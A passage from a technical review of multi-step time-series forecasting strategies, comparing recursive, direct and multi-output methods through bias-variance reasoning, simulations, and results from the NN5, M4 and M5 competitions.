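|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 26% |

Doubling the standard deviation of the shocks from 0.25 to 0.5 almost quadruples the bias, as the formula predicts. At a standard deviation of 1, the formula is too crude, but the bias is still large.

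Estimation error partly offsets the recursive strategy's bias. When the forecaster has to estimate f, the one-step forecast varies across training series with some variance η², and this variation has the same averaging effect as a shock. Ben Taieb and Atiya derived a step-2 bias of about ½(η² − σ²)f″ for a model with no other bias. They concluded that high variance tends to make the recursive strategy's bias worse, but η² and σ² have opposite signs in their formula. If η² is a fifth of σ², as it might be on a short series, the bias is a fifth smaller than it would be if f were known.

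The noise bias probably did not decide the results of these simulations at step 2. Away from its switch, NLAR is nearly linear in the latest value. Its second derivative there never exceeds 0.022, so the missing term is at most about 0.01 when the shocks have variance 1. In the STAR process, the second derivative can reach about 10, but the shock variance is only 0.0001, so the missing term is at most about 0.0005. The term can matter at later steps. While the STAR series is well above zero, a small shock grows by about half at each step. By step 10, the error variance of the fed-back value can be hundreds of times the shock variance, and the missing term grows with it.

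### Averaging simulated paths

A forecaster can remove the noise bias and still use the one-step model. At each step, the forecaster adds a random shock to the one-step forecast and feeds the sum back into the model, instead of the point forecast alone. Continuing to the last step produces one path, and averaging many such paths at each step estimates the expected value.

In the sine example with a standard deviation of 0.5, two paths with shocks of +0.5 and −0.5 are almost enough to remove the bias. They give 2·sin(2.5) = 1.20 and 2·sin(1.5) = 1.99, which average 1.60, the true expected value. With random shocks, the average of 500 paths is typically off by about 0.02, a tenth of the bias they remove.

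Clements and Smith (1997), in *The Performance of Alternative Forecasting Methods for SETAR Models*, tested this on threshold autoregressions, which follow one linear formula below a threshold and another above it. They simulated 1,000 series for each pair of slopes, with a threshold at zero and normal shocks of standard deviation 0.5. For each series, they fitted a threshold model of the right form to 200 observations and forecast the next 10. The table gives the MSE relative to that of forecasts made by averaging 500 simulated paths. The direct forecasts come from a separate threshold model for each step.

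| Slope below zero | Slope above zero | Point forecast fed back, step 2 | Point forecast fed back, step 5 | Direct, step 2 | Direct, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

These processes are linear on either side of the threshold, so f″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, and the kink alone causes the bias. With slopes of 0.6 and −0.8 and a one-step forecast of exactly 0, the recursive forecast for step 2 is also 0. The true expected value is −0.28, because a shock in either direction at step 1 makes the expected value at step 2 negative. The bias persists at later steps. The expected next value is zero or less whatever the current value is, so the long-run average of the series is below zero, while the recursive forecast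 settles at zero.

The direct strategy mostly avoids this bias, but its MSE was 2% to 5% higher than that of recursion with simulated paths. The true two-step relation is a smooth curve, so a direct model with two lines is slightly misspecified. It also uses the data less efficiently than a correct one-step model. Recursion with simulated paths was therefore the most accurate approach even on nonlinear series, when the model was correct.

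Averaging simulated paths also requires the right noise distribution. When Clements and Smith generated series with skewed shocks, simulating the paths with shocks drawn from the model's past residuals was sometimes more accurate than using normal shocks, though rarely by much more than 2%. Measurement noise would instead make the simulated shocks too large, because it inflates the residuals without affecting later values.

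The advantage of averaging simulated paths disappeared on real data. Clements and Smith forecast US gross national product from 1991 to 1994 with a threshold model refitted at each date. At steps 2 to 5, feeding back the point forecast gave an MSE 8% to 14% lower than averaging paths with normal shocks. Drawing shocks from past residuals was nearly twice as bad as drawing normal shocks at step 5. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 12 forecast dates. But the fitted model also changed with the years of data included, and a wrong model simulates the wrong paths.

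### Why the recursive strategy had the highest variance

The recursive strategy generally had high variance, contrary to the usual belief, and for most processes the variance increased considerably with the horizon. Ben Taieb and Atiya attributed the increase to uncorrected errors that accumulate.

A calculation for nearest neighbours shows how recursion can lose. A forecast that averages K neighbours has a one-step estimation variance of about σ²/K. At step 2, the recursive forecast contains a second error of this size, plus the first one multiplied by the slope f′. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the variance is

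(σ²/K)·(1 + f′² + 2f′ρ).

A direct forecast averages K values from two steps ahead, each with noise variance σ²(1 + f′²), so its variance is (σ²/K)·(1 + f′²). The recursive forecast has the same variance when its two errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and a higher variance when f′ρ is positive. In LAR, f′ is 1.32, so if ρ = 0.5, the recursive variance is 4.06σ²/K and the direct variance is 2.74σ²/K. A positive correlation is likely in a series that changes slowly, because the input at step 2 resembles the input at step 1 and shares some of its neighbours. The direct forecaster can also use a larger K for step 2, where the targets are noisier, while the recursive forecaster keeps the K that suits step 1.

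In the AR(1), by contrast, recursion had the lower variance because one-step least squares used all the information in the data about a single coefficient. Nearest neighbours estimate the function separately around each input, so iterating them does not have this variance advantage. A neural network of the right form is closer to the AR(1) case, which is consistent with the recursive strategy's better results with networks on NLAR and LAR.

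### Does the direct strategy lose because it has fewer rows?

Recursion still did relatively better on short series, despite its variance. Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute this to the edge effect, in which a direct model for step h loses h − 1 training rows. They measure data adequacy by residuals per parameter, which is the number of training errors that the fitting procedure minimises divided by the number of parameters it estimates.

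A network with two lags and two hidden units has 6 weights into the hidden units, including intercepts, and 3 into the output, for a total of 9. With T = 50, the step-10 direct model trains on 50 − 2 − 10 + 1 = 39 rows, or 4.3 residuals per parameter. A multi-output network for ten steps has the same 6 weights into the hidden units and 3 for each output, for a total of 36. It also trains on 39 rows, but each row gives ten residuals, so it has 390/36 = 10.8 residuals per parameter.

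| T | Recursive (one-step model) | Direct, step 10 | Window of steps 8 to 10 | Multi-output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 24.7 |
| 400 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 77.8 | 108.1 |

The measure exaggerates the multi-output network's advantage because the ten errors in a row share many of the same shocks, so they carry less information than ten independent errors. It is correct for linear models, where the multi-output model has 390 residuals for 30 coefficients and the direct model has 39 for 3. Both have 13 residuals per coefficient, and they produce the same forecasts if they use the same rows.

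Green and colleagues use the approximation that a direct model's estimation variance is inversely proportional to its number of rows. Under this approximation, having 39 rows instead of 48 raises the variance by 23% with 50 observations. The increase is 10% with 100 observations and 2% with 400.

Estimating each step separately raises the variance of the direct strategy far more than losing rows does. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.9, the large-sample formulas give a step-10 slope variance of 5.94/T for the direct strategy and 2.85/T for the recursive one. The formulas leave out the lost rows, so this ratio of 2.1 comes from ignoring the link between the steps. Including the lost rows raises the ratio to about 2.5 at T = 50 but leaves it near 2.1 at T = 400.

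The multi-output results also suggest that lost rows are not the main cause of the direct strategy's variance. A multi-output model has only 39 rows for every step, as few as the direct model with the fewest rows, yet its variance was generally lower than the direct strategy's.

The effect of isolation is clearest with nearest neighbours. Apart from the few extra rows that the direct strategy has at early steps, its variance can differ from that of the multi-output strategy only through the choice of K and the lags. The direct strategy selects these separately for each of the ten steps, using fewer than 50 rows each time, so a chance pattern can lead to 4 neighbours for one step and 15 for the next. The multi-output strategy selects them once, based on all ten steps. Ben Taieb and Atiya also attribute the direct strategy's high variance with neural networks to isolation, and note that unrelated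 models can produce unrealistic jumps from one step to the next.

If the lost rows matter less than fitting each horizon's model in isolation, they cannot be the main reason that the direct strategy catches up on long series. As the series grows from 50 to 400 observations, the direct strategy loses a smaller share of its rows, but this lowers its variance relative to the recursive strategy's by only a fifth. Meanwhile, the variance of every strategy falls to roughly an eighth, if it is proportional to 1/T. The direct strategy's excess variance then becomes too small to matter, and the recursive strategy's remaining bias determines which of the two is more accurate.

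### Why multi-output forecasts are biased at early steps

The multi-output strategy had low variance but a very high bias at the first few steps, for example with neural networks on NLAR and STAR. Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute this bias to the training criterion, which sums the squared errors over all steps. Errors are larger at later steps, so those steps dominate the sum.

LAR shows how uneven the weights are. Its irreducible noise has variance 1 at step 1, 2.7 at step 2 and 5.5 at step 10. The variances over all ten steps sum to 44.3, of which step 1 contributes 2% and steps 6 to 10 contribute 60%.

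However, irreducible noise biases a forecast only through the settings that the steps share, because no choice of parameters can change the noise itself. In a nearest-neighbour forecaster, the best K is larger where the targets are noisier, and a K that suits the later steps smooths the first step too much. As a rough guide, with a single input the estimation variance is proportional to σ²(h)/K, where σ²(h) is the noise variance at step h, and the squared bias is proportional to K⁴. If the function is equally curved at every step, the best K is proportional to the fifth root of the noise variance. The average noise variance over the ten steps of LAR is 4.4 times that of step 1, so the shared K is about 35% larger than the best K for step 1. This makes the squared bias at step 1 3.3 times as large, and the sum of squared bias and variance 25% larger.

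In a neural network, the forecast steps share the hidden units and the penalty on large weights. With at most five hidden units, a network can reduce its total error by fitting the patterns that matter for later steps and fitting the sharper pattern at step 1 less well. Iterating a model trained on all steps has the same problem, and usually has more bias because a single one-step model must also produce every later forecast.

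Training on a window of three neighbouring steps avoids most of the early bias, since neighbouring steps have similar error sizes. Ben Taieb and Atiya recommended this kind of compromise as the best overall choice. They preferred the recursive strategy for short series and for models likely to be well specified, the direct strategy for long series, and full multi-output for short series with long horizons. The window strategy needs as many models as the direct strategy, but the block strategy needs fewer.

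## The NN5 competition: 111 series of cash withdrawals

Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulated series had no weekly pattern, missing days or public holidays. Daily business data often have all three, as do the 111 series of NN5, a 2008 competition for neural networks and other machine-learning methods. Each series records how much cash customers withdrew each day from one UK cash machine. It covers 735 days from 18 March 1996, and entrants had to forecast the next 56. The series are now publicly available in the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021).

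Pritzsche (2015), in the master's thesis *Benchmarking of Classical and Machine-Learning Algorithms*, found that the day of the week matters most in the average of the 111 series. Withdrawals also rise at the end of the month, probably because employers pay salaries then, and they change around Christmas and Easter. The 56-day forecast period, 23 March to 17 May 1998, includes Easter. The training data contain only two earlier Easters, and the first falls within three weeks of the start, so a model with lags longer than three weeks cannot learn from it.

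### How the competition measured error

The competition scored each series by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or SMAPE:

SMAPE = (100/H) × Σ |ŷ(h) − y(h)| / [(ŷ(h) + y(h))/2],

where ŷ(h) is the forecast for step h, y(h) is the actual value and the sum runs over all H = 56 steps. The final score is the average over the 111 series. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 200.

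If customers withdraw 20 units, a forecast of 25 scores 22 and a forecast of 15 scores 29, so a forecast that is too low gets a worse score than one that is too high by the same amount. On a day with no withdrawals, any positive forecast scores 200, which adds 3.6 points to the average for that series. The split of squared error into noise, bias and variance does not apply exactly to this measure, but all three still affect it.

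*Using String Invariants for Prediction Searching for Optimal Parameters* (2016) reproduces the full ranking. The winner, Wildi, scored 19.9 with a statistical method. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats values from the previous cycle, scored 28.8, and a naive forecast of an unchanging level scored 48.4.

### Eight variants, twelve set-ups

Ben Taieb and colleagues also ran an experiment on these series in their 2011 review, which appeared in a journal in 2012. They used one learning method throughout, a form of nearest neighbours called lazy learning, so that only the strategy would differ. They tested eight variants: the recursive, direct and DirRec strategies, two versions of multi-output and three of the block strategy.

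About 2.5% of the values were missing or zero. They replaced these with the median of whichever values were available a week and a year to either side. For inputs, they looked up to 200 days back and kept the lags with a significant partial autocorrelation, about 24 per series on average. They then varied three further choices, for a total of 12 set-ups:

- Seasonal adjustment: either none, or removing the day-of-week and day-of-month patterns before forecasting and restoring them afterwards.
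- Input selection: either keeping all the chosen lags, or searching for the subset that gives the most predictable relation between inputs and targets.
- Number of neighbours, K: using the K with the lowest estimated error, averaging the forecasts from all values of K equally, or weighting them by their estimated accuracy.

The block strategy ran only without input selection, because combining that search with the choice of block size took too much computing time.

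In the pre-competition phase, they tested every variant on the last 56 of the 735 days, with forecasts from three start dates a week apart. They then refitted the models and forecast the 56 days that the competition had used for scoring.

### Results

The table gives the SMAPE when the forecaster averages the forecasts from all values of K with equal weights. The multi-output column shows the version that did best before the competition.

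| Phase and preparation | Multi-output | Recursive | Direct | DirRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-competition: neither | 20.69 | 21.95 | 22.19 | 40.73 |
| Pre-competition: input selection | 20.65 | 22.21 | 22.73 | 40.57 |
| Pre-competition: seasonal adjustment | 19.19 | 19.39 | 20.41 | 20.67 |
| Pre-competition: both | 18.81 | 19.14 | 20.07 | 21.03 |
| Competition: neither | 21.57 | 23.71 | 23.06 | 40.37 |
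| Competition: input selection | 21.83 | 22.45 | 23.14 | 39.88 |
| Competition: seasonal adjustment | 20.18 | 21.39 | 21.65 | 21.58 |
| Competition: both | 20.28 | 21.39 | 21.54 | 21.48 |

The best set-up before the competition used both seasonal adjustment and input selection. With it, multi-output scored 18.81, recursive 19.14 and direct 20.07. On the competition data, the same set-up gave 20.28, 21.39 and 21.54 respectively.

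The recursive strategy had a lower SMAPE than the direct one in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered 12 set-ups in each of two phases. The multi-output version that chooses K by its estimated error beat the recursive strategy in all 24, though sometimes by less than 0.1. The block strategy did about as well as multi-output when averaged over several block sizes. Choosing a single block size was riskier, and without seasonal adjustment or input selection it scored 22.15 in the pre-competition phase, worse than the recursive strategy.

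Ben Taieb and colleagues tested whether such differences were due to chance by ranking the strategies on each series and comparing their average ranks, with a correction for the number of pairs compared. The test statistic for two strategies is the difference between their average ranks divided by √[k(k + 1)/(6N)], where k is the number of strategies and N is the number of series. With five strategies and 111 series, the divisor is 0.21.

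In the best pre-competition set-up, the average ranks were 2.38 for multi-output, 2.57 for recursive and 3.82 for direct. The multi-output and recursive strategies did not differ significantly, but both were significantly better than the direct one. On the competition data, the ranks were 2.32, 2.96 and 3.94, in the same order, and all three differences were significant.

The recursive and direct strategies differed by only 0.15 points of SMAPE on the competition data, but their ranks were far apart. Recursion was more accurate on most series but probably did badly on a few, since its average SMAPE has a higher standard error (0.63) than that of the direct strategy (0.47).

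The tests treat the 111 series as independent, but all the machines were in one country and were affected by the same holidays and paydays. The competition phase covers a single eight-week period, and a strategy that happened to suit that period could look significantly better on 111 series at once, so the tests overstate the significance of the differences between strategies.

### What the multi-output strategy shares

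Without input selection, the direct and multi-output forecasters use the same inputs and training rows, so they can differ only in K. This is a more modest difference than Ben Taieb and colleagues suggest when they credit the multi-output strategy with preserving the dependence between future values.

To choose K for a single step, the direct forecaster leaves out each neighbour in turn and predicts its value from the others. If the K neighbours' values have mean m, the error for neighbour j is

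K(yⱼ − m)/(K − 1).

The forecaster squares these errors, averages them and picks the K with the lowest result. For K = 2 the result is (y₁ − y₂)², so K = 2 looks excellent whenever the two neighbours agree by chance.

If the neighbours differ only by normal noise of variance σ², the estimated error averages 2σ² for K = 2 and 1.11σ² for K = 10, so the larger K should be selected. But the estimate for K = 2 comes from a single pair, and it falls below 1.11σ² about 54% of the time. Choosing 2 neighbours instead of 10 raises the estimation variance from 0.1σ² to 0.5σ².

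The multi-output forecaster averages the estimated error over all 56 steps before choosing one K. If the noise at different steps were independent, the average for a pair would fall below 1.11σ² less than 1% of the time. Withdrawals on neighbouring days are related, so this happens more often in practice, but one choice based on 56 steps is still much steadier than 56 separate choices.

With seasonal adjustment and no input selection, averaging over all values of K helped the direct strategy more than multi-output, as expected if unstable choices of K are the direct strategy's main problem. Replacing the single best K with an equal average cut the SMAPE gap between the direct strategy and the comparable multi-output version from 2.48 to 1.20 points before the competition, and from 2.87 to 1.38 on the competition data. The remaining gap probably comes from the upper limit on K, which the researchers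 tuned separately for each model on 56 days of validation data, so the direct strategy needs 56 limits and multi-output only one. Averaging lowered SMAPE by 1.88 points before the competition and 2.33 on the competition data for the direct strategy, and by 2.22 and 1.73 for the recursive strategy. Recursion probably gained so much because it also selects a new K at every step.

Their other multi-output version explicitly uses the dependence between values to choose K. It appends each candidate forecast to the series and picks the K that changes the autocorrelations least. Bontempi and Ben Taieb had argued in 2011 that a forecast sequence should keep the statistical properties of the training series. With a single K, this version was more accurate than the error-based one in all four comparisons with seasonal adjustment and less accurate in all four without it. With averaging over K, the two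 never differed by more than 0.1 points.

Later researchers have drawn broader conclusions from the result. Moreira cites the study as showing that multi-output models preserve the covariance of the forecast errors, but the experiment did not measure that covariance. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) cites it in support of multi-output forecasting with neural networks. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) cites it when describing the strategies, and all nine of its neural architectures forecast every step at once. Such networks share hidden units between steps rather than K, so the NN5 result is only indirect evidence about them.

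### Seasonal adjustment and input selection

Seasonal adjustment lowered the SMAPE in 38 of 39 pre-competition comparisons. Without it, a past stretch is useful as a neighbour mainly if it starts on the right day of the week. With 679 training days, a longest lag of 200 and 56 days to forecast, there are 424 past stretches, but only about 61 start on any given weekday. Adjustment makes all 424 usable, which is like having a much longer series.

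The adjustment also reduced recursion's disadvantage against multi-output, from 1.26 to 0.20 points in the pre-competition phase and from 2.14 to 1.21 on the competition data. The direct strategy's disadvantage on the competition data barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.47.

DirRec changed most, from about 40 to about 21. It adds every earlier forecast to its inputs, so by step 56 it has on average 24 original inputs and 55 forecasts. The distance calculation weights all inputs equally, so 70% of the inputs that determine the neighbours are forecasts. During training, these inputs are actual values and look very informative. During forecasting, they are averages of several past stretches and tend to be flatter than real weeks. A flatter forecast leads to poorly matched neighbours, which make the next forecast flatter still.

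Ben Taieb and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the scores fit it. DirRec's score of 40 is closer to the 48.4 of the unchanging-level forecast than to the 28.8 of the seasonal naive forecast, as expected if DirRec had lost most of the weekly pattern. Input selection did not help, perhaps because it was also based on the inputs' actual values. Recursion also feeds back its own forecasts, but it keeps about 24 inputs, and any input lagged by more than 56 days is still a real observation at the last step. With the weekly pattern removed from the data, a flat forecast adds little error, and DirRec performs about as well as the direct strategy.

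Input selection had smaller and less consistent effects. Combined with seasonal adjustment, it improved the recursive, direct and multi-output forecasts by 0.25 to 0.38 points before the competition. On the competition data, the gains were at most 0.11 and multi-output got slightly worse. Input selection had its clearest effect on the competition data without seasonal adjustment, where recursive forecasting scored worse than direct with all inputs (23.71 against 23.06) but better with selected inputs (22.45 against 23.14).

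### Other methods on the same data

The seasonal adjustment came from *Forecast combinations of computational intelligence and linear models* by Andrawis, Atiya and El-Shishiny (2011), who finished second in the competition. Atiya also worked on the study by Ben Taieb and colleagues, which used the same pre-competition test period, so the two studies' scores are comparable.

| Method | SMAPE, pre-competition |
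|---|---|
| Gaussian process, iterated | 19.90 |
| Gaussian process, direct | 21.22 |
| Neural network, iterated | 21.11 |
| Simple moving average | 19.55 |
| Multiple regression, three versions | 18.94 to 19.11 |
| Combination of methods | 18.95 |
| Multi-output nearest neighbours | 18.81 |

A Gaussian process forecasts by weighting past outcomes according to how similar their inputs are to the current ones. With this model, the recursive strategy beat the direct one by 1.32 points, so its advantage was not limited to lazy learning.

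The moving average is the more surprising entry because it beat both Gaussian processes and the best direct nearest-neighbour forecast before the competition, which scored 20.07. Once the calendar patterns are removed, these series seem to consist largely of a slowly changing level and daily shocks that do not last. Banks know exactly how much cash was withdrawn, so there is little measurement noise, but a shock that lasts only one day affects a forecast in the same way. In the earlier calculations, such noise hurt recursive forecasts that used few lags, and the 24 or so inputs here may have protected them.

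The multi-output forecast scored 20.28, which would have beaten every machine-learning entry in the competition. The best of those, by Andrawis and colleagues, scored 20.4. Ben Taieb and colleagues chose the forecast's set-up fairly, using only the pre-competition results, but they built it after the competition, with the runner-up's seasonal adjustment and another entrant's method for filling gaps. The lead of about 0.1 points is much smaller than the standard error of 0.53.

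### Why earlier studies disagreed

The studies that Ben Taieb and colleagues hoped to reconcile used linear regression, neural networks, hidden Markov models and nearest neighbours, each on different data. Weigend and colleagues favoured recursion over direct forecasting in 1992 for sunspots and exchange rates, as did Bontempi and colleagues in 1999 with local learning. Atiya and colleagues favoured the direct strategy in 1999 for river flow, and three other studies between 1994 and 2009 reached the same conclusion. In 2006, Sorjamaa and Lendasse found DirRec better than both on a series from a Santa Fe Institute competition and on Polish electricity demand.

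Kline (2004) and Cheng and colleagues (2006) reported worse results for multi-output forecasting than for recursive or direct forecasting. The two studies that favoured it were by Bontempi (2008) and by Bontempi and Ben Taieb (2011). Both men also worked on the NN5 study, and all three studies used local learning, so the NN5 result is not independent support for multi-output forecasting.

The NN5 experiment suggests how such conflicts arise. With the same learner and the same series, input selection reversed which of recursive and direct forecasting was more accurate, and seasonal adjustment halved DirRec's error. Two studies that prepared their data differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

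But the experiment could not show how series length affects the ranking, because every series had 735 observations. In the simulations by Ben Taieb and Atiya, the nearest-neighbour version of recursion became less accurate relative to direct forecasting as series grew to 400 observations. Here, nearest-neighbour recursion was still usually more accurate at 735, perhaps because the horizon was 56 steps instead of 10, so direct forecasting involved many more separate choices that could be wrong. The researchers also fitted each series separately, whereas a pooled model would have had more than 80,000 observations.

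### Later tests with other learners

Pritzsche forecast the NN5 series recursively with support vector machines, neural networks, random forests and boosting. He refitted 11 of the best models with a hybrid strategy, which uses seven direct models for the first week and feeds their forecasts back in as inputs for later weeks. By average rank over all 56 days, the recursive version was better for 9 of the 11 models, though only barely in one case. In the first week, when the hybrid is the same as the direct strategy, the recursive version was better for 8 of the 11.

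Pritzsche's best SMAPE was 19.6, from a recursive support vector machine that also used calendar information such as the weeks around Easter. The winning entry scored 19.9 and the multi-output forecast 20.28. Pritzsche acknowledges that a fair comparison would have required choosing the model from the training data alone. Even so, the result suggests that a good learner with calendar inputs can make up for the recursive strategy's disadvantage against multi-output.

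*Using String Invariants* reports the opposite ranking for an unusual method that compares strings of past values. Over 56 steps, iterating the method was less accurate than forecasting directly, and the paper attributes this to accumulated error. This is weak evidence about strategies in general, because even the direct version scored 38.8, ten points worse than the seasonal naive forecast. On a noise-free sine wave, iterating the same method was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.023 at step 3, against 0.062 for the direct forecast.

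*Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Prediction using Multiple-Output Support Vector Regression* (Bao, Xiong and Hu, 2014) tests the recursive, direct and multi-output strategies with support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. In the multi-output version, the tolerance applies to the combined error over all steps, so each training row has the same weight in every step's regression. The steps also share three tuning settings, which the direct strategy must choose separately for each step.

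The three strategies were also compared on the 111 monthly business series of NN3, an earlier competition, with 18 months to forecast. Multi-output ranked first by SMAPE and direct second, while recursive ranked below even the seasonal naive forecast. By ordinary percentage error, direct ranked first and multi-output third. Most differences between the three strategies were not significant.

The differences were clearer on two kinds of simulated chaotic series, where multi-output was significantly better at most horizons. The recursive strategy was usually the worst on the Hénon map, a simple noise-free equation whose output looks random. Chaos multiplies small errors at every step, so recursive forecasts from a slightly wrong one-step model can be far off even without noise, although Ben Taieb and colleagues had listed chaotic series as a case that suits recursion. Bao and colleagues chose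 inputs by one criterion for multi-output and by another for the recursive and direct strategies, so the inputs may explain part of the difference.

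## The M4 and M5 competitions: one model fitted to many series

Ben Taieb and colleagues fitted each NN5 series separately, so no model could learn from more than 735 values. A pooled model, which many papers call a global model, has a single set of parameters fitted to the training rows of many series.

In the earlier example with 50 observations and three lags, the direct model for step 24 has 24 rows for 4 coefficients, and estimation error adds about 17% to the noise variance. With 1,000 similar series, the pooled version has 24,000 rows for the same 4 coefficients, and estimation error adds about 0.02%. Pooling also helps the one-step model, but its estimation variance was already smaller, so recursion's main advantage on short series mostly disappears.

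Fitting one model to many series introduces bias when the series differ. Suppose half the series are AR(1)s with φ = 0.9 and half have φ = 0.7, all with the same variance. Their true four-step slopes are 0.66 and 0.24. A pooled direct regression with one lag estimates the average, 0.45, which is wrong for every series, and adding more series does not correct it. By the large-sample formulas, the pooled regression is still more accurate than separate direct regressions if each series has fewer than about 49 observations. A pooled recursive model is more accurate than separate recursive models only below about 29 observations. A flexible model can reduce this bias if its inputs distinguish the two kinds of series.

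### M4: 100,000 mostly unrelated series

The M competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis has run since 1982, compare forecasting methods on large collections of real series. M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series from fields such as finance, industry and demography.

| Frequency | Series | Steps to forecast | Shortest series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 |
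| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 |

With a yearly series of 13 observations, a direct model that forecasts step 6 from one lag has only 7 training rows. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* gives short individual series as one possible reason neural networks did poorly in earlier competitions.

Slawek Smyl's winning M4 entry used exponential smoothing to estimate a level and seasonal pattern for each series separately, and a pooled recurrent network to forecast what remained. The network forecast the whole horizon at once, which is the multi-output strategy. The runner-up, by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, used a pooled tree model to weight the forecasts of nine standard methods. Most of these, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, extend a one-step model to later steps, as the recursive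 strategy does.

The top two entries therefore used different strategies, but they also differed in almost everything else, so their ranking is not evidence that either strategy is better. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, add that both were about as accurate as the median of four statistical forecasts. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* similarly found ordinary recurrent networks competitive with ARIMA and exponential smoothing in many situations, but not reliably better. It recommends removing seasonality before fitting a pooled network unless the series have similar seasonal patterns.

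### M5: daily sales at Walmart

M5, held in 2020, used related series of daily unit sales for 3,049 products in 10 Walmart stores in the US, from January 2011 to June 2016. Not every store sold every product from the start, and many of the 30,490 series are mostly zeros. Entrants had up to 1,941 days of history and had to forecast the next 28. They also knew the prices, the holidays and the days on which customers could use food benefits.

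The organisers added the product forecasts up to 11 higher levels, from single products across all stores to total sales, for 42,840 series in all. For each series they computed

RMSSE = √(MSE of the 28 forecasts ÷ MSE of forecasting each past day by the day before).

The M5 organizers weighted each series' score by sales revenue and gave each of the 12 aggregation levels equal weight. The 30,490 product-store series therefore accounted for only a twelfth of the final score.

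The winner, YeonJun In, was an undergraduate at a South Korean university. He used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. His method had five steps:

1. He divided the data into pools in three ways: by store (10 pools), by store and product category (30) and by store and department (70).
2. For each pool he fitted a recursive model, which forecasts one day ahead and uses its own forecasts to update inputs such as recent average sales.
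3. For each pool he also fitted a non-recursive model, which has no such inputs and so can forecast all 28 days without feeding anything back.
4. Both kinds of model maximised the likelihood of a Tweedie distribution, which allows many exact zeros and a long tail of large values.
5. Each series belongs to three pools and so has six forecasts, which he averaged with equal weights.

This made 220 models. Even a store-department pool holds about 436 series, or up to 800,000 rows. Each non-recursive model covers all 28 days, so it isn't the direct strategy defined earlier. Its sales inputs must be at least 28 days old to be available for the last day, so it doesn't use the latest four weeks of sales even when forecasting tomorrow.

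In's M5 entry scored 0.520, 22.4% better than the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, an exponential smoothing method. Most of the gain came at the higher levels of aggregation. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by about 40% on average for total sales, but by only 3% at the three lowest levels, where sales are hardest to predict.

| Place | Score | How the entry produced 28 days |
|---|---|---|
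| 1 | 0.520 | Average of recursive and non-recursive trees |
| 2 | 0.528 | Trees with calendar and price inputs but no past sales, adjusted towards a neural network's forecasts for the higher levels |
| 3 | 0.536 | Average of 43 recurrent networks, run recursively |
| 4 | 0.536 | Non-recursive trees, with a separate model for each week |
| 5 | 0.536 | Recursive trees, rescaled to recent average sales |

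In M5, the entries in third to fifth place forecast the horizon in three different ways and had the same score to three decimals. As in M4, they also differed in their models, pools of series and inputs.

### Recursive and non-recursive forecasts tested separately

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, ran a more controlled test. They used the winner's inputs to fit one recursive and one non-recursive LightGBM model to all 30,490 series together, then forecast five consecutive 28-day windows, ending with the competition's test period.

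| Days forecast | Product-store: recursive | Product-store: non-recursive | Total sales: recursive | Total sales: non-recursive | All levels: recursive | All levels: non-recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,830–1,857 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.597 | 0.680 |
| 1,858–1,885 | 0.824 | 0.852 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.669 | 0.683 |
| 1,886–1,913 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.658 | 0.515 |
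| 1,914–1,941 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.477 | 0.652 |
| 1,942–1,969 (final test) | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.660 | 0.510 |
| Mean | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.459 | 0.420 | 0.612 | 0.608 |

For individual products in individual stores, recursion was more accurate in all five windows, by about 2% on average. For total sales, each method was much more accurate than the other in some windows. In the final test, the single non-recursive model scored 0.510, better than the winning entry, while the recursive one scored 0.660, barely better than the benchmark. Four weeks earlier, the recursive model had been the more accurate of the two, and Ma and Fildes concluded that the final ranking was "somewhat of a lottery".

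Estimation variance probably doesn't explain recursion's 2% advantage at the product-store level. When Ma and Fildes reran the winner's code with its smaller pools, the advantage was still 2%, even though a store-department pool has about a seventieth of the rows. If variance were the cause, the gap should have widened as the pools shrank.

Fresher inputs are a more likely cause, since the recursive model starts from the latest sales. The fourth-placed entry's result also suggests this. It fitted a separate non-recursive model for each week, so the first week's model could use sales from a week earlier. Over the same five windows, it averaged 0.589 across all levels, compared with 0.664 for the winner's non-recursive models by store. Both used 10 store pools and similar inputs, but nobody varied only the age of the inputs. M5 therefore does not show how recursion compares with 28 separate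 direct models that all start from the latest sales.

The rankings also don't isolate the effect of pooling. Ma and Fildes fitted a separate linear regression to each product-store series, without past sales as inputs, and these regressions had an average score of 0.928 at that level. The pooled non-recursive trees scored 0.851, but they had more inputs and could model nonlinear relations, so pooling accounts for only part of the gain. Pool size had little effect. Fitting one model to all the series, instead of 70 models to separate groups, lowered the product-store error by just over 1% with either strategy.

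### When averaging helps

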